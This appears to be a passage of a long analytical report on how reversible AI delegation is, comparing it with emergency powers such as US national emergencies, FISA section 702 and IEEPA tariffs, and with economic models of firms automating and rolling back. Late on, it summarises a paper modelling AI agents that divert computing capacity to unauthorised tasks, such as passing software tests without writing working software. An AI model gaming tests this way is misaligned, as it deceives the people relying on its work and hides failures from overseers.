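The correlation doesn't establish that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already intends to dismantle the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and the 2019 edition acknowledges that an emergency may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as a cause of further decline. The study also measures the quality of democracy, not how long emergency powers last. The link to reversal is an inference, based on the idea that judges, journalists and opposition parties lose their ability to end an emergency where democracy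 erodes. Lührmann and Rooney argue that even if the opposition wins, the new leaders have less incentive to restore the old rules while they secure their own position.

Changes a government makes under an emergency can also become permanent law. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government combined emergency measures with a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Ending the emergency measures would not by itself restore that autonomy.

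A claims model cannot do any of this to a manager who wants to switch it off. The contrast is weaker when a state delegates, because the police can use surveillance-targeting software against people who object to it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of AI as a normal technology.

### When automated work goes back

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, published in July 2026, contains a corollary entitled "Irreversibility of Automation", which looks like a direct refutation of the case for easy reversal. The risk-adjusted costs that its model compares, for the person and for the AI, are

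$$\tilde{C}_H = C_H + \lambda R_H, \qquad \tilde{C}_A = C_A + \lambda\,(\omega_1 R_{\text{rel}} + \omega_2 R_{\text{comp}} + \omega_3 R_{\text{rep}})$$

Here $C$ is the ordinary cost, $R$ is risk, and $\lambda$ is how much the organisation minds risk. The AI's risk has three parts: reliability (errors), compliance (legal exposure) and reputation (public backlash). Their weights $\omega$ vary by sector, so compliance might matter most in a hospital and reputation in customer service.

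Suppose that at some date the AI's risk-adjusted cost, $\tilde{C}_A$, is below the person's cost, $\tilde{C}_H$. The corollary is that the work never reverts to the person, provided that $\tilde{C}_A$ never rises, $\tilde{C}_H$ and the organisation's constraints stay fixed, and switching costs are negligible. This follows almost immediately because a cost that starts below a fixed level and never rises stays below it.

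The same conditions show when the work would go back to people. Suppose an insurer pays £8 for a person to assess a claim and £1 for AI to do it, and prices each point of risk at £1. The person carries 1 point of risk, for a total cost of £9. The AI carries 5 points (2 for reliability, 2 for compliance and 1 for reputation), for a total of £6. Then a newspaper reports a run of wrongly refused claims, and the AI's reputational risk rises from 1 point to 5. The AI now costs £10, and every claim goes back to people at once, because in this model all the work goes to whichever option costs less. If the scandal had added only 2 points, the AI would have cost £8, still less than the person, and would have kept the work.

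*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* cites research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgement. An organisation may therefore return work to people who do it worse, which would make delegation easier to reverse than it should be.

According to the paper, work could return to people because of human upskilling, greater AI risk, new regulation or switching costs that are no longer negligible. Switching costs don't belong on this list, because they make automation harder to reverse. If going back costs the insurer the equivalent of £3 a claim in hiring and retraining, the AI keeps the work at £10, and its cost would have to pass £12 before the insurer returned to people. The corollary assumes these costs are negligible, so its title overstates what it proves, as does the paper's later description of AI-driven change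 as "directional and irreversible".

### Freedom to stop and ability to stop

The main reply to the case for easy reversal is that an arrangement with no formal entrenchment can still be deeply entrenched in practice. A manager can cancel a subscription in an afternoon, but cannot rehire the people who used to do the work, or revive procedures that nobody has followed for three years, that quickly.

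Park adds a reason why the manager may not try. The limits a supplier builds into a model don't stop an organisation from cancelling the whole service, so they mostly obstruct partial reversal, where the organisation keeps the tool but takes back the judgement. But they can also keep people from seeing a reason to reverse, because users may not notice options the model never proposes. Park argues that without diagnostic tests an organisation cannot tell whether it is exercising judgement or inheriting it.

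Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control supports the reply in one respect. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they reject human review of every AI decision as a general solution, because in most settings either reviewers approve decisions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. They expect people to keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. People who audit a claims model can still stop it, but they get little practice at assessing claims. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will stay in control, firms could still find it very hard to take the work back.

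Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, the area where Hendrycks and colleagues think withdrawal would be most dangerous. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

The reply is weakest for new deployments. In Shu and Wei's model, the reversal gap starts at zero and widens with use, so a firm that discovers its mistake in the first year can go back easily. Some companies and public bodies have given work back to people. Errors like the sepsis tool's are more dangerous because a firm may not discover them until the staff who could have taken over have left.

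## Whether expiry dates end emergency powers in practice

Much of the case that AI delegation is hard to reverse starts from its lack of an expiry date. How much that matters depends on how well expiry dates end emergency powers. The United States is a useful case because since 1976 one law has limited every national emergency to a year unless the president renews it.

### One year at a time

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had never ended. A special Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, according to the writer Becky Little. The oldest was the bank emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Harry Truman declared another in 1950 over the fighting in Korea, and according to Good Authority it later served to justify sending troops to Vietnam. The Act ended all four and set a procedure for new ones.

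The president declares an emergency in an executive order or proclamation, publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sends it to Congress. The declaration gives access to powers in other statutes. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one such power concerning garbage disposal at sea. Presidents have mostly used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets them block foreign property and restrict dealings with foreign countries and people.

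Each emergency lapses on the anniversary of its declaration unless the president, during the 90 days before, publishes a notice that it will continue. The president can renew an emergency any number of times without anyone's approval.

Congress can end an emergency sooner. Under the U.S. Code, each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority reach a final vote in each house.

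Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled by 7 to 2 in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive this way. *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha*, from the watchdog group POGO, explains that such a decision is legislation, which the constitution requires to pass both houses and then go to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency over a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

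*Trust the Process*, by Manne and Weinberger, describes Congress's attempt to end the emergency that Donald Trump declared at the southern border in February 2019. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, and Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On the same turnout, an override would have needed 40 more votes in the House and 8 more in the Senate. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

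So the yearly deadline does force a decision, but the person who makes it is the one who holds the power.

### Ninety-one declarations

The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration since 1979 with its latest legal status. In late June 2026 it had 91 entries. The totals below count a declaration as in effect if it was less than a year old or the president had published a notice continuing it within the past year.

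| Status on 24 June 2026 | Declarations |
| --- | --- |
| In effect | 47 |
| A president ended it | 31 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Expired on its anniversary | 1 |
| No record of an ending or a continuation | 4 |
| Ended in 2021, reinstated in 2025 by a new declaration (one of the 47) | 1 |
| Declared in 2024 or 2025, now over a year old, no continuation notice | 6 |

The median date of the 47 emergencies in effect is 1 April 2015, so the typical one is about 11 years old. The six recent emergencies without a notice are hard to classify as active or lapsed, because Trump modified at least three of them in February 2026, after their anniversaries had passed. Including all six raises the total to 53 and lowers the median age to about 7.6 years. The Preamble counted 48 earlier in 2026.

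These ages exaggerate how long a typical emergency lasts, because long emergencies stay in the total after short ones have dropped out. Following a fixed group gives a fairer measure. Of the 56 emergencies that presidents declared before 2016, 24 (43 per cent) were still in effect more than ten years later.

Counting the emergencies that presidents ended also overstates how often emergency powers lapsed. Eight of the 31 concerned export controls or weapons proliferation, and both subjects are under a declared emergency today. In several cases, the same order ended one emergency and declared the next.

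The Act's automatic lapse accounts for one of the 91 endings, or five if the four cases with no record lapsed as the Act requires. The yearly renewal deadline may also have prompted officials to end emergencies they would otherwise have forgotten, but the list doesn't show whether it did.

### Four entries from the list

The oldest entry is the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979, when he blocked Iranian government property ten days after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has continued the emergency, which was 46 years old in June 2026.

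In April 1980, Carter declared a further emergency over Iran in Executive Order 12211. A January 1981 order revoked its prohibitions but left the emergency in effect, and the Brennan Center has found no sign that anyone terminated or continued it. Under the National Emergencies Act, it should have lapsed in April 1981. If it did, automatic expiry worked, but it ended a declaration that no longer restricted anything.

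Only one emergency is recorded as having expired. Executive Order 13159 declared it in June 2000 to protect Russian government property connected with uranium taken out of nuclear weapons, and it expired on 21 June 2013. The expiry changed nothing because Barack Obama had declared a new emergency a year earlier that in practice protected the same property. He revoked the replacement in May 2015.

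The national emergency declared in Executive Order 12957, on Iranian oil, may have lapsed by accident. Obama continued it on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office, and Trump issued the next notice on 12 March 2018. The Brennan Center counts a year from Obama's notice and concludes that the emergency technically lapsed for two months. But the National Emergencies Act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, 15 March, and on that reading Trump renewed the emergency three days before the deadline. Presidents have expanded it four times since then.

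These four cases were chosen because they are odd, so they don't show what usually happens. They do show that an expiry date can do little to stop a president who wants to keep a power, and that a declared emergency may give the president no power. Iraq is another example of the second point. In 2014 Obama terminated the main provisions of a 2003 emergency but left the emergency in place, and Trump continued it again in May 2026.

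### Storms, epidemics and sanctions

Nearly all the long-lived emergencies are sanctions programmes under IEEPA. Other emergencies have varied more in how long they lasted. George W. Bush suspended wage rules in the area hit by Hurricane Katrina and restored them eight weeks later. Obama's swine flu emergency of 2009 has no continuation on record and should have lapsed within a year. The Covid emergency lasted three years, until Congress ended it in April 2023 with a resolution that Biden signed. The emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 remains in effect.

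People can see when a storm has passed, but sanctions respond to the conduct of a foreign government, which may go on for decades. The declaration is also the legal basis for blocking the property, so a president who let it lapse would release the assets and lose something to bargain with. Renewing it only requires publishing a notice. This explanation is an inference from the list, but it fits the pattern well.

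The age of an emergency also seems to be a poor measure of how much power the executive has gained and kept. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) finds surprisingly little abuse of emergency powers until recent years. She writes that before 2019 presidents declared only five emergencies that did not rest on IEEPA, all in response to sudden events. In her view, this changed with Trump's border declaration, which he made to fund a wall when there was no sudden crisis.

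Presidents have also begun to declare emergencies more often. A New York Times analysis of the Brennan Center's data, printed in The Spokesman-Review, found an average of about seven declarations per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025. The list for June 2026 shows 11 in the first 17 months of Trump's second term. Most of those are too recent to have reached the yearly deadline more than once.

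### How fast countries return to normal

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examines how quickly countries returned to their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share returned very rapidly. Countries with certain political characteristics took very long, and some may never return in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution's emergency provisions give the executive more power.

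This measures the condition of rights, while the Brennan Center's list tracks the legal status of emergencies. A government can end an emergency on paper while its courts and newspapers stay weaker than before, or keep one on paper for decades with little effect on its citizens. The condition of rights is arguably the better measure of whether authority comes back. The finding that many countries recover fast counts against any general claim that emergency powers ratchet, which Posner and Vermeule had already doubted on other grounds.

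The link with executive power is a correlation and may not be causal. Countries where leaders already dominate politics may both write constitutions that favour leaders and recover slowly whatever the text says. The study also did not test expiry dates, but its finding may be relevant to them because a strong executive could find it easier to extend its own emergency, as American presidents do.

An expiry date also ends emergency powers only if the government obeys it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

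Part of this pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and in countries with a better rule of law. This may be partly because governments in countries with strict rules have more legal limits they can violate.

### Pandemic rules in the American states

In *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, Makridis and McLaughlin (2022) tried to measure a ratchet directly, using annual data on the regulatory restrictions in force in each US state. They first checked that the data predicted standard measures of pandemic policy, such as stay-at-home orders and business closures. Restrictions related to Covid-19 grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021. States that leaned Democratic accounted for most of the increase, and differences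 in demographics or household income did not explain the link with party.

Makridis and McLaughlin present this as evidence of ratcheting, but their figures stop in 2021 and the federal emergency ran until April 2023, so they cover only the rise. The figures also begin in 2018, too late to establish how fast regulation was growing before the pandemic, and Higgs's test depends on that earlier trend. McLaughlin also came to the subject with a view. *A Fresh Start* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer, 2022) calls the accumulation of regulation "a chronic problem" in its first sentence. These limitations do not show that the growth rates are wrong.

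State legislatures then moved to limit emergency powers. Stanford Law School's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* reports that they adopted 191 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, and that all but 17 limited it. A closer study of 65 laws in 24 states found lasting restrictions on what officials may do in future emergencies. Seven states limited the power to close businesses, and five prohibited mask mandates. Some shortened the time a governor's declaration can run without the legislature. Officials in those states came out of the pandemic with less authority than they had before it, contrary to the idea that emergency powers ratchet upward. Michelle Mello, one of the researchers, thinks the change is dangerous for the next epidemic.

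Some emergency measures did expire. During the pandemic, officials suspended many existing rules, such as limits on truckers' working hours and on the areas ambulances may serve. CEI, a group that campaigns for deregulation, complains in *What happened to never-needed regulations* that many of these rules came back as soon as the emergency ended. The authority to waive them had depended on the emergency, and nobody passed a law to replace it. CEI concludes that reformers should not take shortcuts, but the episode also shows expiry working as intended on powers that lacked enough support in the legislature.

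### When the legislature has to renew

The National Emergencies Act lets the holder of a power renew it, while an ordinary sunset clause leaves that decision to the legislature. How well an expiry date limits a power therefore depends partly on who can renew it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best recent example, although it is not strictly an emergency power, because it doesn't depend on a declared crisis. It let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the calls and emails of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008, after a temporary 2007 law had expired, and lawmakers regularly extended it from then on, according to News from the States.

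Until 2024, section 702 of FISA, a US surveillance law, looked like a temporary power that never ends. When Congress extended it that year, it used the deadline to write into law the internal approvals that FBI staff need before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The statute cannot explain the whole drop, since the FBI had those procedures before Congress made them law.

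The law then expired on 12 June 2026 without a deal to renew it. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that transition rules keep any existing order in force until it expires, and that the court overseeing the programme had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law's end. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, with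 evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so most of the programme would probably end.

Few people in Washington expect Congress to let section 702 stay lapsed. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, a figure also reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to restore the power before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups opposed a quick renewal and want officials to get a warrant before searching Americans' communications. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include an extension in the annual defence bill.

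Even when a statute does lapse, presidents can sometimes continue its powers on another legal basis. A week before section 702 expired, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Presidents have filled such gaps before, using emergency declarations to keep export controls running after the ordinary export control statute had expired under its sunset clause. The Brennan Center's list includes six of these declarations titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and the latest, from August 2001, is still in effect.

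A legislature can also let an emergency end but keep some of its powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. Before it ended on 1 November 2017, parliament passed an ordinary law that preserved milder versions of several emergency powers, including searches of homes and restrictions on the movements of suspects. Those measures also had an expiry date, but parliament removed it in 2021. A count of emergencies would list France's as lasting two years and would leave out home searches made under the newer law.

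### The tariffs that a court ended

An expiry date did not cause the largest recent reversal of an American emergency power. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. The American Society of International Law lists rates of up to 25 per cent on imports from Canada and Mexico, up to 145 per cent on certain Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10 per cent on all trading partners.

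On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Court started from Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to lay taxes and duties. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The tariffs therefore stayed in force until the Supreme Court's ruling, about a year after the first of them, on Chinese goods, took effect in February 2025.

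Trump ended the tariffs the same day but kept the emergencies. On 24 March he continued the trade-deficit emergency for another year, although it no longer supported the tariffs he had declared it for. In January 2026 he had also declared an emergency over Cuba, with tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that he dropped those tariffs but maintained the emergency. He later expanded it to impose sanctions on people responsible for repression in Cuba.

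A court could end the tariffs because the president needed a statute to impose them, and the statute did not cover them. A private firm needs no statute to let a model assess its insurance claims, so an opponent of the model has no grant of authority to challenge. Public agencies differ because their powers come from law.

### Who gives the answer

A sunset clause requires someone to decide by a known date whether to renew a power. Officials have usually let storm powers and pandemic waivers lapse, but they have nearly always renewed sanctions. Surveillance powers were renewed with conditions until Congress could no longer agree on the conditions. The outcome depends partly on the kind of power and on whether the person deciding would lose anything by refusing to renew it.

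The lack of an expiry date is therefore a smaller disadvantage for AI delegation than a comparison of the legal texts would suggest. If an insurer reviews its claims model every January, but the manager who runs the model also conducts the review, renewal may soon become routine, as it does when a president renews a sanctions programme. An expiry date is a stronger check when somebody else has to agree to the renewal. In the public sector, where Open Rights Group wants sunset clauses for AI, an elected council could do this. Few private firms have anybody outside the management who could, apart from a regulator.

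An expiry date is also easier to honour when something can replace the power. When the last section 702 orders run out, the agencies can still apply for individual warrants under an older part of the same Act, and a court already handles those applications. An insurer that had lost its claims assessors would have no such fallback.

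## When competition punishes one firm for withdrawing AI

An insurer that has kept its claims assessors could quickly return decisions to them, but rivals that still use AI might then undercut it. People who worry about this tend to conflate two claims about unilateral rollback, in which one firm stops delegating to AI while its rivals continue. The first is that rollback costs the firm money. The second is that it is futile, because the rivals take over the work and AI decides as many claims as before.

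Whether withdrawing AI is expensive for a firm and whether it returns decisions to people are separate questions. Suppose an insurer pays £2 million a year more for human assessors and keeps all its customers. The withdrawal is expensive, but people now decide those claims. Now suppose the insurer withdraws AI from a loss-making line of pet insurance, raises the price to pay for assessors, and loses every customer to a rival that uses AI to decide claims. The insurer is better off without the line, but AI still decides as many pet claims as before.

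### Why firms automate more than suits them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) is mostly about the first claim. Its model has $N$ identical firms, and each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate. The saving $s$ is the wage minus the cost of having AI do the job. The demand loss $\ell$ is the spending that the industry loses when a firm replaces one worker, because workers buy the industry's products. The friction $k$ sets how fast integration costs rise as a firm automates more.

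Take a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.30, so that $s$ is 0.70. If workers spend half their wages on the industry's products, and replaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income elsewhere, then $\ell$ is 0.35. Profit per job for firm $i$, which automates a share $\alpha_i$ of its jobs, is

$$\pi_i = \pi_0 + s\,\alpha_i - \frac{\ell}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j - \frac{k}{2}\,\alpha_i^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the profit per job if nobody automates. The firm keeps the whole saving on its own jobs, but all $N$ firms split the lost spending equally. Automating one more job therefore costs the firm only $\ell/N$ in lost sales, and it carries on until

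$$\alpha = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all the lost spending and automate a share $(s-\ell)/k$ of their jobs. With ten firms and $k = 1$, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its jobs when choosing separately, compared with 35 per cent at the joint optimum.

No firm automates when the number of firms, $N$, is at most $\ell/s$. The ratio is 0.5 in the example, so even a single firm would automate. The threshold matters when AI saves little. If AI cost 0.80 instead of 0.30, the ratio would be 1.75. A single firm would then leave all the work to people, while ten firms would each automate 16.5 per cent of it, although automating none would be best for them jointly.

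### What one firm loses by going back

Falk and Tsoukalas's profit equation implies what happens to a firm that returns to the joint optimum alone, though they don't work it out. The figures below, which are not in their paper, show profit per job as a fraction of a wage, compared with an industry in which nobody automates.

| Situation | The firm that goes back | Each other firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
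| All ten firms automate 66.5 per cent | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| One firm returns to 35 per cent | −0.038 | 0.023 |
| All ten firms return to 35 per cent | 0.061 | 0.061 |

A firm that goes back alone loses about 0.05 of a wage per job, but if all ten go back, each gains the same amount. Both amounts equal $\tfrac{k}{2}(0.665-0.35)^2$ because the lone firm moves as far from its own best level as the group moves towards its best level.

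A firm with 1,000 jobs at a wage of £40,000 loses about £2 million a year if it alone withdraws AI and takes workers back. Its nine rivals gain about £4 million between them, because those workers spend part of their wages on the rivals' products, so the industry as a whole gains.

The loss doesn't depend on what the rivals do. A firm in this model would automate 66.5 per cent whether the other nine automated everything or nothing, and either way it would lose 0.05 by going back to 35 per cent. The pressure to automate comes from the saving on the firm's own wages, and the rivals matter because they absorb most of the harm that its layoffs cause. In the familiar picture of an arms race, by contrast, the pressure grows as more rivals adopt.

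### When customers leave

In the model, when one firm withdraws AI, no work shifts to rivals that still delegate, because all firms produce the same amount and split sales equally. Total automation therefore falls.

Customers may leave a firm that raises its prices or slows down. Suppose a firm with a tenth of the market cuts its automation from 66.5 to 35 per cent. If it keeps its customers, automation across the industry falls by 3.15 points. If a fifth of its customers leave for the other firms, its market share drops to 8 per cent and the fall is only about 2.5 points. The leakage, meaning the part of the reduction lost when customers move, is 20 per cent, the same as the share of customers who left.

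The two shares are always equal if the firms automated to the same degree beforehand, so the rollback still reduces industry-wide automation as long as any customers stay. It can increase automation only if customers move to firms that automate more than the withdrawing firm ever did. If the rivals in the example automated 90 per cent of their jobs, industry-wide automation would rise once more than about 57 per cent of the firm's customers had left. Unilateral rollback therefore defeats its own purpose only if nearly all the customers leave, or if many of them choose a much more automated firm.

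In another version of Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms can take sales from each other. AI produces more per job than a person does, and each firm's share of sales depends on how much it produces. Suppose AI did 2.3 times as much work per job as a person and nine firms stayed at 66.5 per cent automation. A tenth firm that returned to 35 per cent would see its share of the industry's sales fall from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is roughly the loss of a fifth assumed above. The loss would probably be larger, because more productive AI would lead the rivals to automate more than 66.5 per cent.

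How many customers leave also depends on what they think of AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a premium law firm competing with a cheaper challenger, where some clients restrict the use of AI on their cases and others are flexible. When the challenger improves its offer to flexible clients and the premium firm doesn't change its own use of AI, the premium firm does best to charge more and do less work, probably because its remaining clients are the least inclined to leave. If clients who forbid AI bring in 80 per cent of a firm's fees, a rival that uses AI can win at most the other 20 per cent. The premium firm may not notice the loss, because in a growing market its hours can stay steady while its share falls.

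### The gap between adopting and returning

A firm can also be slow to return work from AI to people because switching costs money. Suppose adopting an AI system costs a firm £10,000 per job, returning the work to people costs £15,000, and the firm plans five years ahead. It adopts AI when this saves more than £2,000 a year per job, since five years of savings must cover the £10,000. It returns the work to people only when AI costs over £3,000 a year more than they would. The reversal gap between these thresholds is therefore £5,000 a year per job.

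Within that range, whether a firm uses AI depends on whether it has already adopted it. If AI costs 1 a year more than people, a firm that already uses it keeps it, but an otherwise identical firm that never adopted it would be worse off starting.

The planning horizon matters as much as the costs. A firm that looks only two years ahead adopts AI when it saves more than 5 a year and abandons it when keeping it costs over 7.5 a year more than going back, a gap of 12.5 between the two thresholds. Firms under pressure for quick results are therefore likely to be slower to adopt AI and much slower to abandon it.

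*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms with the same asymmetry. Automating has a one-time cost for integration and severance, and rebuilding a team has another for recruitment, training and lost know-how. A firm gets occasional chances to reorganise, and declining one only delays the cost until the next. If AI's disadvantage is steady, the firm therefore returns to people once its yearly loss from AI exceeds the yearly interest on the cost of going back. At an interest rate of 10 per cent and a reversal cost of 15, a loss of just over 1.5 a year would be enough. A more patient firm would go back at a smaller loss, but it would still tolerate some loss first.

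Lost skill is one reason that giving up AI is harder than adopting it. In the default case of *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), experts adopt AI once it earns more than their own work, but a population that relies on AI goes back only when it earns less than about a third of what expert work earns.

None of this requires a competitor. The corollary on irreversible automation in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* and the basic single-period model in *The AI Layoff Trap* both omit switching costs. The single-period model treats a firm that returns to 35 per cent as if it got back part of its integration cost, a refund worth 0.16 of a wage per job. If the firm has already spent the money, going back alone costs it about 0.21 of a wage per job, four times the earlier figure, which included the refund.

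### What the model of overautomation omits

Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model assumes that AI does each job exactly as well as a person. If errors instead cost 0.16 of a wage per automated job in refunds, complaints and rework, a firm at 66.5 per cent automation can return to 35 per cent on its own and break even. At 0.315 of a wage, 35 per cent becomes the firm's own best level, so it needs no agreement with other firms to return. But if the firm cannot recover its integration costs, errors must cost about 0.67 of a wage per automated job before returning is profitable. That is almost the entire saving from using AI, so a firm that regrets buying a mediocre system might still be right to keep it.

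A firm can stop its own AI's errors by withdrawing it, but its rivals' AI errors will still affect it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divert some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing software tests without writing software that works. When many agents do this, firms' demand for labour falls, which lowers wages and makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents' objective gives some weight to profit, this draws them back to useful work. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the chance of an economy-wide loss. Such a loss would cut profits but not the agents' test scores, so the prospect of it makes useful work less attractive to them.

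Suppose this common loss has a 2 per cent chance of happening and would destroy half of all output. Every firm's expected income is then 1 per cent lower, including that of a firm that has given up AI. Each firm treats the risk as something it cannot affect, so each installs more AI than would be best for everybody. In Pinter's one-sector model, a small cut in AI capacity therefore raises welfare if all firms make it together. In his two-sector example, a charge on AI in one sector raises welfare but a charge in the other lowers it, because cutting AI in one sector changes prices and therefore what AI agents do in the other.

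Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert across an economy. Pinter asked several leading language models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little extra risk "for now". This exercise makes the assumptions explicit but hardly counts as evidence.

The model also treats all firms as identical. By the same reasoning, a firm with half the market would bear half of the demand loss and stop automating at 52.5 per cent, so the largest firms in an industry have the most reason to hold back. A firm with unusually good staff or unusually poor data saves less by automating and would lose less by going back.

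The argument that firms would gain by returning together depends on automation costing workers their income, which it has seldom done so far. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that among US firms that use AI, 66 per cent use it to augment tasks and only 2 per cent have reduced employment. They did find falls in employment where firms deploy AI across business functions or invest in it operationally. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's digest *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of surveyed firms said AI had no effect on their employment over the past three years.

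If replaced workers lost no income, $\ell$ would be zero. Firms would then automate 70 per cent of their jobs, which would also be the best level for them jointly. Going back would still be costly for a firm acting alone, but the firms would gain nothing by doing so together.

Some economists reject the idea that layoffs caused by AI will shrink demand. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, calls it an old error restated. He was writing about an essay by Citrini Research, which Falk and Tsoukalas cite, not about their model. One form of the objection is that owners will spend the money their firms save on wages. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this, and by their formula it changes little. If owners spent half of their profits on the industry's own products, firms in the example would automate 63.6 per cent instead of 66.5, and the joint optimum would stay at 35.

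A more serious weakness is that Falk and Tsoukalas's measure counts money and not goods. In the basic model, ten firms at 66.5 per cent produce as much as ten firms at 35 per cent, and weaker spending lowers the price. The firms lose revenue, but customers who still have an income pay less. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that they understate what consumers gain when AI raises output. The joint optimum is therefore best read as the level that suits the firms' owners.

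### When enough rivals keep their people

In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, a firm never gains by returning to human workers, however many rivals have already done so. Banerjee and Wang reach a different result by assuming that firms with human teams earn more from each extra customer, for example because they can customise the service or take responsibility for it. Automated firms earn less from each extra customer but have a smaller payroll, so they do relatively better when the market is small. Since local wages pay for local services, each firm that automates shrinks the market.

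An invented example with fixed wage rates shows how a firm can lose money by withdrawing AI alone. All amounts are in units of one firm's full payroll. Outside customers spend 2 in the local market, and workers spend half their wages there. A firm with a human team earns 0.25 more per unit of market size than an automated firm, but automation saves 0.6 of the payroll. If every firm keeps its people, the market is 2.5 and a human team earns an extra 0.625, which is more than the extra 0.6 it costs. If every firm automates, total wages per firm fall to 0.4, the market shrinks to 2.2, and a human team would earn only 0.55 extra. Both situations are stable because no firm gains by switching alone. A firm that rebuilds its team when all others have automated loses 0.05, but rebuilding becomes profitable once more than two thirds of firms have teams.

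The threshold rises sharply as AI gets better at working unattended. If the advantage of a human team falls from 0.25 to 0.245, a firm needs five sixths of the others to keep their people, up from two thirds. Improving AI can therefore lead an industry to automate even though keeping people would still be profitable for every firm if they all did it.

Expectations also matter, because a firm can reorganise only occasionally and has to guess what the others will do in the meantime. Banerjee and Wang show that from the same starting point, firms may all automate because they expect the market to shrink, or all rebuild their teams because they expect it to grow. Expecting rivals to automate can therefore be enough to make withdrawing AI a mistake for a single firm.

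Banerjee and Wang treat Falk and Tsoukalas's result as the region of their model where spending from wages is too weak to matter. To see which region applies, they use revenue-to-payroll ratios in US professional services and published estimates of how spending circulates in local economies. Where AI works with low or medium autonomy, a firm's best choice is to keep people, whatever its rivals do. With high autonomy the best choice depends on what rivals do, and with still more autonomy it is always to automate. The figures illustrate the model and don't establish which region any real industry is in. As AI gets better at working alone, more industries should move towards the region where a firm never gains by going back to human workers.

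### When going back alone pays

A firm that has automated too much can profit from cutting back alone. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm that had automated 90 per cent of its jobs would gain about 3 per cent of a wage per job by retreating to 66.5 per cent. Competition encourages this kind of correction.

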